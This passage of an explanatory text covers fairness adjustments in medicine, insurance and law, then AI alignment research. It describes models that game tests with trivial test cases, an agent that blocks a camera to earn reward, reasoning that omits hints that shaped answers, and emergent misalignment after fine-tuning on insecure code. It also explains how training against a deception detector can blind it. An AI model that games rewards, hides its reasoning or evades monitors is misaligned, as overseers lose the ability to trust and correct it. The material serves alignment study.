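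| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier roughly doubled the error for Black patients and reversed its direction. Fitting a new equation without race spread the error across all patients, but widened the gap in error between the groups from 3.2 to 7.5, so the new equation was worse judged by accuracy alone. A national task force still recommended it in September 2021, and American laboratories began to adopt it.

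The direction of an error can matter more than its size. An estimate of kidney function that is too low gets a patient to a specialist and onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead doctors to reduce drug doses or turn away a healthy kidney donor. The task force judged the change worthwhile for Black patients, who had waited longer for transplants. In 2023 the US transplant network began requiring hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the lost time. Over 14,000 patients received credit in little more than a year.

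Inker's team also found a way to avoid most of the trade-off. Equations that used both creatinine and a second blood measurement, cystatin C, were more accurate, and the differences between the groups were smaller even without race. Race had been a rough stand-in for whatever makes creatinine levels differ, so a better measurement made it less useful. Adding cystatin C solved the problem better than just removing race. The new equations still include sex, which hardly anyone has objected to.

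### Sex in European insurance prices

Insurers in Europe used to charge young women less than young men for car insurance because the women had fewer and cheaper accidents. A 2004 EU directive banned such differences but let member states permit them if accurate statistics supported them. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 21, 2012. The judges held that an exception with no time limit contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment, and they did not dispute the statistics.

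The European Commission then explained which proxies insurers could use. They could still charge more for powerful engines, even though men drive more of them, because an engine's power itself affects the risk. This is the distinction between the €100 of the price due to the engine and the €60 due to sex in the example of the two engine sizes. The Commission's test allows the feature but does not set how much weight it may have.

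After the ruling, comparison sites still reported that men in Britain paid more on average than women. The permitted features could explain this, since men tend to drive more and in more expensive cars. Insurers may also have relied more on proxies for sex. The economist Stephen McDonald compared British quotes for different occupations before and after the ruling, and found signs that young drivers in jobs held mostly by women had become cheaper to insure than those in jobs held mostly by men.

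Under the ban, young women lost their discount on car insurance. Men buying an annuity, which pays a yearly income until death, lost the higher payments they had received because they die earlier on average. In each case, the other sex gained. These effects do not refute the ruling, which rested on a principle of equal treatment, but they make it hard to describe as protection for women.

### The law in the United States and the European Union

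American law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, and it covers most decisions that use race openly. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without good reason. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma for better jobs. The rule shut out most Black employees and had little to do with the work. It would have been legal if the company had shown that the jobs needed a diploma.

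The two doctrines can conflict, because finding and correcting a disparate impact requires data on race. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the law professor Pauline Kim argues that many such corrections are lawful and do not illegally discriminate against white people. Courts have since become stricter about the open use of race. In 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from considering race in admissions, which rules out the separate cutoffs in the admissions example. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives.

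Federal enforcement against disparate impact has also shrunk. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to such cases and to begin repealing the rules behind them. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot change a statute, so workers can still sue. States can also go further than federal law. Since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and specifically from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Most US states still let car insurers use sex to set premiums, but California has banned this since 2019.

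In the EU, indirect discrimination works much like disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or from their personality traits. Several COMPAS questions that the survey respondents disliked collect this kind of evidence. A program that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime remains legal. The act also bans systems that infer race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces, with a few exceptions.

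The AI Act also deals with the conflict between banning the use of a trait and checking for its effects. European data protection law generally forbids processing data on race or health without a special justification. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, the act lets developers process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, as long as they protect it and delete it afterward. The act's requirements for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

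## Rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning instead of its answer

Bans on using race or sex restrict the information a model receives. With language models, people can also judge the reasoning, because these models often write out the steps of a solution before the answer. Outcome supervision trains a model with feedback on only the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step that leads to it. Supporters of process supervision present it as a method of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. As with an annotation mask, people decide which reasons are acceptable, so process supervision also depends on how well they judge.

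### The case for supervising the process

In April 2022 Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant, published *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people often trust work before seeing its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. An AI system could earn trust in the same way. If someone asked it whether iron supplements would help them, it would search for studies, check whether each one tested similar people in a randomized trial with a low risk of bias, and combine the studies that passed. People could demonstrate or correct each of these small tasks separately.

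The essay gives two main reasons to prefer process supervision. First, it works where nobody can observe the outcome in time, as with forecasts decades ahead or public policy decisions. Training on outcomes favors tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. Second, process supervision has no outcome measure to game. Developers who train on outcomes can't write down a goal like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward something measurable instead. A capable system may then find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

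The second reason is too strong as stated, because a system can also game human approval. Holden Karnofsky makes a more limited claim in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). In his version, the system is rewarded for producing a plan that looks good to people, never for how the plan turns out. It might still learn to mislead whoever reads the plan, but it gains nothing from manipulating the rest of the world, which is much harder to monitor.

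Ought credits the underlying ideas mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. In 2014 Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which take the actions an overseer would approve of. In 2020 Uesato and other researchers proposed separating the feedback on an action from the action's consequences, so that an agent would gain nothing by tampering with the feedback.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues that Karnofsky's version does not depend on readable reasoning. The system may think for hours in a way nobody can follow, as long as it has no contact with the outside world while it does so. People then judge its proposed action before anyone carries it out, and their judgment is used to adjust only the thinking that led to that proposal. Training therefore never reinforces an action because of what happened afterward. Byrnes contrasts this with Ought's version, which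 relies more on keeping the unreadable part of the computation small. He had first objected to process supervision because each readable step is itself the outcome of hidden thinking. This matters less if the aim is only to avoid accidentally rewarding dangerous actions, but Byrnes adds that a system trained this way could still acquire bad long-term goals.

### Three ways to reward the same solution

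Suppose a model has to find half of 16/64 and writes three steps:

1. We need to divide 16/64 by 2.
2. Cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4.
3. Half of 1/4 is 1/8, so the answer is 1/8.

The answer is right, but crossing out digits is not a valid rule because it would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. In the terms used for images, the rule is a shortcut.

Developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to judge such solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer, and a program can label the solutions by checking their answers. Because 1/8 is correct, all three steps get the label "correct". Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, both trained outcome reward models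 this way.

A process reward model learns from people who read the steps and mark the first mistake. Here they would mark step 1 correct and step 2 wrong. The trained model gives each step a probability of being correct, and Lightman and colleagues multiply these to score the whole solution:

score = p(step 1 correct) × p(step 2 correct) × p(step 3 correct)

With invented figures, the solution above might score 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. A solution that divides 16 and 64 by 16 in step 2 might score 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.91.

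Since labeling steps by hand is expensive, developers often estimate the labels. In one method, described in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), a model continues the solution from each step eight times, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. Once the digits are cancelled, all eight would start from the correct value of 1/4 and probably end at 1/8, so the false step would get as good a label as a valid one. Because these labels are based on final answers, they miss mistakes that don't make the answer wrong.

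The third method changes how rewards train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Ordinarily, training credits each action with

reward for this action + expected rewards for all later actions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the later rewards with an overseer's judgment:

reward for this action + approval

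Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted because it ignores later rewards, but the overseer can consider the action's later effects.

Suppose the overseer gives crossing out digits an approval of 0.2 and proper division 0.6, and a right answer earns 1. Suppose also that crossing out digits happens to give the right answer in every training problem, while the model still gets only half of its answers right by proper division.

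| Credit for step 2 | Crossing out digits | Dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Step reward plus later reward for the answer | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| MONA | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Adding step rewards to ordinary reinforcement learning narrows the gap in this example, but training still favors the false rule. Under MONA, the reward for the answer trains only step 3. MONA trains the model to divide, even though the model will get more training answers wrong for a while.

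### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check how many solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. For each problem, a model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model.

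| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating solutions written by people | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating solutions written by people | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
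| Imitating solutions written by people | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training on full solutions, with a few words of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But it left many more faulty steps behind the right answers. One model stated that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day", then correctly worked out that he uses 12 in two days. The figures for faulty steps are rough, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

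The outcome reward model's predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside math. Faulty steps in math usually lead to a wrong answer, but in other domains bad behavior can improve the measured result. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

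The OpenAI study by Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more human labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. GPT-4, fine-tuned to write solutions one step per line, produced many solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of difficult math problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer. On 234 questions from new exams in math, physics and chemistry, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model scored 63.8%, and choosing the most common answer scored 61.3%.

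This comparison was uneven, since the outcome model had about ten times as many solutions to learn from, and the researchers had chosen the process model's training solutions to be hard to judge. They therefore repeated it with smaller models that all learned from the same solutions, using the large process model in place of human labelers. Training on step labels gave better results at every training set size. Their explanation is that models rarely solve hard problems without a mistake, so the label "wrong" carries little information, while a step label shows where the mistake is.

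Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, called this result a negative alignment tax but added that nobody knew whether it would hold outside math. The announcement also describes a model trained by rewarding each correct step, but in the study, the researchers used the step labels only to train the judge. They did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model is trained against such a judge.

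### Cheating that takes more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained models with rewards for individual steps. In one task, a language model read a description of a small program, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote the program. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program then earned a reward for passing those tests.

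Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so almost any program could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better, although both methods used exactly the same rewards. Models trained with either method tried easy tests, but MONA never credited the test-writing step with the reward the program later received, so it did not reinforce the habit. The researchers had to instruct the model to program badly at the start to leave it room to improve, which made the setup artificial in that respect.

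The researchers used a small simulation to vary the quality of the overseer. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the episode ended once a camera saw a box go in. The agent could collect 2 points by parking one box in front of the camera and then pushing in both. An agent trained with MONA and accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended, while agents trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the most short-sighted agents failed at the task. Agents then needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed, which brought them closer to the horizon at which cheating begins. Good human judgment made training safer here because agents needed to learn less from the results of their actions.

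MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that returns the tests' expected outputs without computing them. Developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge and prevent results from influencing its approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a simulated continuation of the task, cheating over several steps returned.

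### Training on answers after DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose training hardly judged the steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the first version, R1-Zero, earned rewards for math answers that matched the known result, for programs that passed tests, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. During training, its accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for people who take the exam. The model learned to write longer solutions, check them and try other approaches. DeepSeek's researchers had left human examples of reasoning out of this training because they thought such examples might limit what the model would explore. DeepMind had given a similar reason for the strength of AlphaGo Zero.

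DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models of either kind for reasoning tasks, because models in large-scale training learn to exploit the reward models' weaknesses, and retraining the reward models takes a lot of resources. The company had tried process reward models early on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, lists DeepSeek's reasons for dropping them. It is hard to say what counts as one step outside math and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and training against a model that scores steps led to reward hacking.

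This bears on a question the 2023 study left open. Thousands of rounds of training are much more likely to exploit a judge's weaknesses than picking the best of 100 solutions is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a process reward model rewards plausible steps rather than valid ones, the trained model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Checking final answers doesn't work for proofs, which have no final number to check. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek therefore trained one model to look for gaps and errors in whole proofs and used its judgments to reward another model for the proofs it wrote. This brought back supervision of the reasoning, but a model did most of it.

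By 2026 researchers were using process reward models mainly to rank candidate solutions after training, which *Recycling Failures* (2026) treats as their standard use, and to assign credit to individual steps of a long solution. They have a poor reputation as the only training reward. *VeriGate* (2026) calls naive reliance on them problematic and combines step scores with a verifier. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small models, adds that step feedback can produce needlessly long reasoning. Developers now often have the reward models write out a reason before each verdict to make them more careful, as in *ScalePRM* (2025).

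Others are replacing the learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a program check each operation against its declared inputs and outputs. The check needs no human labels, but it covers only what is declared. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge only to predict whether answers are right, and reports that the judge's written reasoning becomes better at checking steps. This fits the 2022 DeepMind finding that a model trained on answers learned to recognize correct steps.

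When an AI agent carries out a task such as using a website, it is often unclear whether a single action is right. Developers therefore estimate the action's value from the outcome, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. These estimates help training, but they reintroduce the dependence on results that Christiano, Uesato and Ought wanted to remove. Step rewards are still used to improve accuracy, but largely not for alignment. Ought partly foresaw this in its essay, which concedes that training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve that measure, and that the history of machine learning favors training on outcomes.

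### Steps that supervisors would not have thought of

An overseer who approves steps in advance has to recognize a good one without seeing where it leads. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible for a system to learn, because its value surprised people. In Go, failing to learn it would be purely a loss, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy people don't understand may be brilliant or may game the reward, and the overseer often can't tell which.

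Step labels for math carry a milder version of this risk. Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers the final answer but no worked solution, to avoid steering them toward one path. They still asked for a negative label on any step that was "either incorrect or unreasonable", and a valid but unusual step can look unreasonable. Labelers also had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. This kept out careless workers, but it didn't test whether labelers would recognize a good idea that the researchers had missed.

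How much is lost depends on what the overseer must understand. In the strictest arrangement Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task alone. In a looser one, the overseer judges how useful the action would be if the AI system carried on, so they can approve plans they understand but could not have devised. An overseer could also consult a team of researchers or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This would allow more unfamiliar plans, but the overseer would have to trust forecasts that might correctly predict a high reward without revealing that the system would earn it by cheating.

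Byrnes expects that rewarding steps will greatly limit advanced systems, because the overseer lacks the knowledge that the system has built up during a project. For example, a system designing an airplane might propose asking a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. The question may be excellent, but the overseer would need to know the whole design to prefer it to a thousand similar questions. Similarly, if the system proposes buying a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of the rules, the overseer can't easily check whether it really is unsure.

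This trade-off also arises with unfamiliar features, and independent tests ease it in both cases. A program that checks every inference in a proof will accept a valid step however strange it looks, so supervisors don't have to see its merit. No comparable test exists for a business plan or a public policy, the kinds of tasks Ought most wanted to help with. MONA's developers proposed their method for systems whose behavior people can no longer evaluate reliably. They considered it unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, whose possible harm they judged to be limited, and recommended closer monitoring for those instead.

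### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes could write that it divided the top and bottom by 16. A grader would then approve every step, and the model would keep the faulty rule. As with heat maps, training can make written steps more plausible without making them match how the model computed its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which may happen in the network's activations.

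Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models' written reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did not mention the position of the stockings. Newer models may do better or worse, but the result shows that a model's steps can be sensible without fully explaining its answer.

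A model's written steps are more likely to affect its answer when it can't solve the problem without them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* makes this argument about judges. If a solution's correctness depends on whether its steps are valid, and a judge needs its written thoughts to predict that correctness, then the thoughts have to contain information about the steps. For an easy question, a model may have worked out the answer before it writes anything. To test whether a model uses a written step, a developer can change the step and see whether the answer changes, just as one can erase the grass from a picture to see whether a model still answers "cow".

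Penalizing bad reasoning that overseers can see may also teach a model to hide it. This is a reason to use written steps as evidence about a model rather than train on them, and some researchers want to supervise its internal features instead. Karnofsky's version of process supervision is less vulnerable to unfaithful reasoning than Ought's, because overseers judge the action a model proposes without assuming they can read the thinking behind it. They can still be misled by proposals that look better than they are.

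### The price of readable solutions

People can only supervise steps they can read, and training on answers alone does not keep the steps readable. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow and switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek began with examples of reasoning in a more conversational style and added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the intended language / all words

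*DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the right language, so 500 words with 50 in the wrong language would earn 0.9. According to the paper, this reward made the model perform slightly worse, and the company accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read. A solution can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow, so this loss is only part of the performance given up by making reasoning readable.

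OpenAI measured readability more directly in 2024, in work on prover-verifier games. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and a much weaker model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training rewarded the prover in some rounds for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others for incorrect solutions that did. This taught the verifier to catch convincing mistakes and the prover to write correct solutions that were easy to check. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the solutions the prover wrote when it was rewarded for correct ones, although no people had taken part in the training.

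When OpenAI trained a model only for right answers, its solutions became harder to check, and people with little time made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model. But the model was also more accurate than one trained to be easy to check, a difference the researchers called a legibility tax. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's earlier claim of a negative tax, because the earlier study used step labels to train a better judge of solutions, while the game restricted how a model could write them.

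Whether clearer steps are worth a loss of accuracy depends on who uses the solution. A student gains little from a right answer without correct, clear steps. An engineer who can run a program against thorough tests may not need to read how the model arrived at it. Developers could also train one model for accuracy and another to rewrite its solutions for readers. The rewritten solutions would help people check the answers without making the first model less accurate, but they would not show how it had found them.

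## Choosing which internal features a model may learn from

A language model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its answer, so some researchers judge the network's internal activity instead. They identify the features a model is learning from its training data, label each one, and have a person or another model decide which to block. Each decision then applies to a meaning, such as "reckless advice", wherever it occurs in the data.

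### Directions with names

A language model reads text in small units called tokens, and each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers (5,120 of them in Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model). One number rarely means much alone, but many concepts correspond to a direction, which is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results measures how strongly the concept is present. Dreyer and colleagues used such a direction when they penalized networks for responding to the brightness of hand X-rays.

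Researchers who know which concept they want can average the activity over texts that show it and over texts that don't, and take the difference as the direction. To find concepts that nobody has specified, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

activity ≈ z1 · d1 + z2 · d2 + z3 · d3 + …

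Each d is a direction and the matching z is its strength, which is zero for most directions on any given token. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses a dictionary with about 131,000 entries for one layer of a smaller model.

A person or a language model names a direction by reading the passages where it is strongest and describing what they have in common. The name is a guess from examples, and whoever makes it can make the same kinds of mistakes as annotators who mark words.

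### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can teach more than developers intend. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the best-known case, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked it about unrelated subjects. Most of the effect disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The insecure code fits two lessons, "write insecure code" and "be malicious", much as the star and moon pictures fitted several rules.

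Helena Casademunt, Neel Nanda and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to block an unwanted lesson without changing the training data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, give the procedure:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the training data and subtract the original model's activity from the copy's.
2. Extract the main directions in these differences, either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation.
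3. Have a person or another model read the passages where each direction is strongest and mark the directions that express the unwanted concept.
4. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it again, deleting the marked directions from its activity at every training step.
5. Stop deleting them once training ends, and test the model on new questions.

The deletion in step 4 is simple arithmetic. For a marked direction q of length 1,

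new activity = activity − (strength of q) · q

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (4, 2), and q is (0.6, 0.8). The strength of q is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.6, −1.2), where the strength of q is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. Strengthening q can no longer help the model fit the training data, so the model has to fit the data another way.

Riché and colleagues tested CAFT in nine setups, each with training data that showed one trait they wanted and one they didn't. In one setup, the data gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They modified CAFT to take its directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait. A language model read the 20 strongest passages for each direction and scored from 0 to 100 how well the direction matched a written description of the unwanted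 trait. They deleted the directions that scored at least 70.

On average, CAFT kept less of the wanted trait or suppressed less of the unwanted one than the best methods did, though the error bars were wide. Those methods instead supply the unwanted trait artificially during training, for example with an add-on that already produces it, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait. They then remove the add-on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested a simplified CAFT on another problem, the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activity. It reported a modest reduction, with substantial traces remaining in every model.

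### What happens to the intended task

Nadaf's result looks much stronger, but the method also eliminated the narrow behavior that the training data were supposed to teach. To find directions for the kind of person who is speaking, Nadaf had a model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as reckless and again after a description of the same speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's activations pointed the same way in four unrelated subjects, before any harmful fine-tuning. Deleting these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting the same number of random directions changed nothing. Riché and colleagues warn that any method that stops a model from learning will also prevent emergent misalignment, so a score of zero is weak evidence unless the model has still learned its task.

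Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a penalty, as Ross and colleagues did with input gradients, and kept most of the intended behavior. They compared the original model with a misaligned one and selected 20 directions that caused misaligned answers when strengthened in the original model and reduced them when weakened in the misaligned model. They then fine-tuned the original model with an added loss that grew whenever one of the 20 moved further in the harmful direction than it had been before fine-tuning.

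The training data in this study was bad advice or insecure code, so the model was meant to give bad advice on one subject without becoming malicious on others. Across six subjects, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, but it made the intended behavior 4.1% less frequent in relative terms and raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. Stronger penalties had worse side effects. In the experiments on financial advice, a moderate penalty lowered misalignment from 40% to 21% with almost no incoherent answers, while one a hundred times stronger lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent.

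Penalizing random directions worked less well or not at all, so the choice of directions mattered, unlike the choice of image regions in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) found that the choice of directions also mattered in a model of medical text. Blocking directions related to artifacts improved the model's predictions, while blocking an equal number related to mortality made them worse.

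### Directions compared with pixel masks

A direction can represent a cube's gray color alone, which a mask cannot separate from the cube. It can also represent something with no location, such as a tone of voice. A person can judge a direction once for the whole dataset but has to draw a mask for each example. Ustaomeroglu and Qu even reused the directions they had found in financial advice to protect models trained on other subjects.

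The method fails if a feature's name is wrong, or if the name is right but the feature is too narrow. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to stop a model from picking up one formatting habit at a time, such as bold type. Most of their methods also reduced other habits, such as tables and emoji, which suggests they had found a direction for decorated text in general. Sparse autoencoders separated the habits better but reduced each one less. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder splits bold type into several features, for example one for each way of coding it, so that blocking one leaves the rest.

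The list of names also has to be complete. Riché and colleagues' judge compared five candidate directions in each of three layers with a description of a trait the researchers already knew about, so it would not have checked for a harmful lesson that nobody had described. Even a list that works at first can be too short. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back despite the penalty. They searched the same layer again, found more directions that could produce misalignment, and kept it lower by adding them to the list.

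Leaving unmarked directions alone lets the model keep valid but unfamiliar features, as the 2017 penalty does. A reviewer who removed every direction without a sensible name would remove those features too.

Blocking a direction can also remove legitimate uses of it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes finding the misleading direction from changes in the model's weights, without labels. The method then blocks only the link that fine-tuning would create between the concept and the answer, so the model keeps what it already knew about the concept. This would suit a case like asthma, where the concept matters and only the association in the records is misleading. But the method doesn't use expert judgment, and some features it identifies as misleading may be valid evidence.

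### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay from a company that studies the insides of neural networks, proposes making the choice of features a regular part of training. In its example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang gets better at math but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire broke down one training update into named directions and found pirate speech and math among them, along with encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". A user could complain about the slang in plain words, and developers would block the pirate-speech directions and keep the math. Goodfire also imagines a language model making this choice for every training example, guided by a written set of principles.

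Goodfire calls its main rule "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change. It reports that deleting the pirate directions from the update fails because the model learns to express them another way. Nadaf's experiment had a similar result. Deleting the speaker directions from the model's activity eliminated misalignment, but deleting them from the weight updates left it at 26.6%, against 26.7% without any deletion. Goodfire writes that other algorithms do make it possible to choose which features a model learns from, but it doesn't describe one for the pirate example.

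Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire tested whether people can predict what a dataset will teach a model. They used pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, and looked for concepts that were more common in the preferred answers. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how the model changed for concepts that ran through the whole dataset, and 58% for concepts tied to particular kinds of question. They also found that the data rewarded complying with unsafe requests and flattering people who asked about physics.

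They then tried to block the unwanted lessons. Their most reliable method subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ · strength of the concept

Varying this term made models of several sizes refuse more harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. It was less effective against unwanted behaviors that appeared only with certain questions. Of four such behaviors, the best methods reliably reduced only one, inventing web links on sensitive subjects.

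### A hallucination detector as a training signal

Goodfire's most detailed result concerns hallucinations, which are false statements presented as facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors, called probes, on a model's internal activity to find factual claims and estimate whether each was false. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels by checking claims on the web. When a probe flagged a claim, the model being trained could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores served as rewards.

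The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, Gemma 3 12B. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself, 13 came from its corrections, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. These figures depend on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The untrained model with the same detector and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so much of the benefit came from monitoring.

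The model lost little ability on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2% on a broad knowledge test and rose from 72.3% to 73.0% on grade-school math, and most other scores barely moved. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini judge every correction would have cost about $344,000. But Gemini also graded the final results, so any mistake Gemini makes consistently would count as a success.

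### The dispute of February 2026

Many AI safety researchers hope to use tools for reading a model's activity as a final check on whether it is deceptive. In February 2026 some of them objected that Goodfire's plan would spoil that check. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all models are deceptive, and that a detector flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones. If it doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 50% to about 10%. Now suppose that after training on the detector's output, it flags only 5% of deceptive models too. The chance that an unflagged model is deceptive is then still 50%, and the developer may not know that anything has changed. The same worry applies to training on a model's written reasoning.

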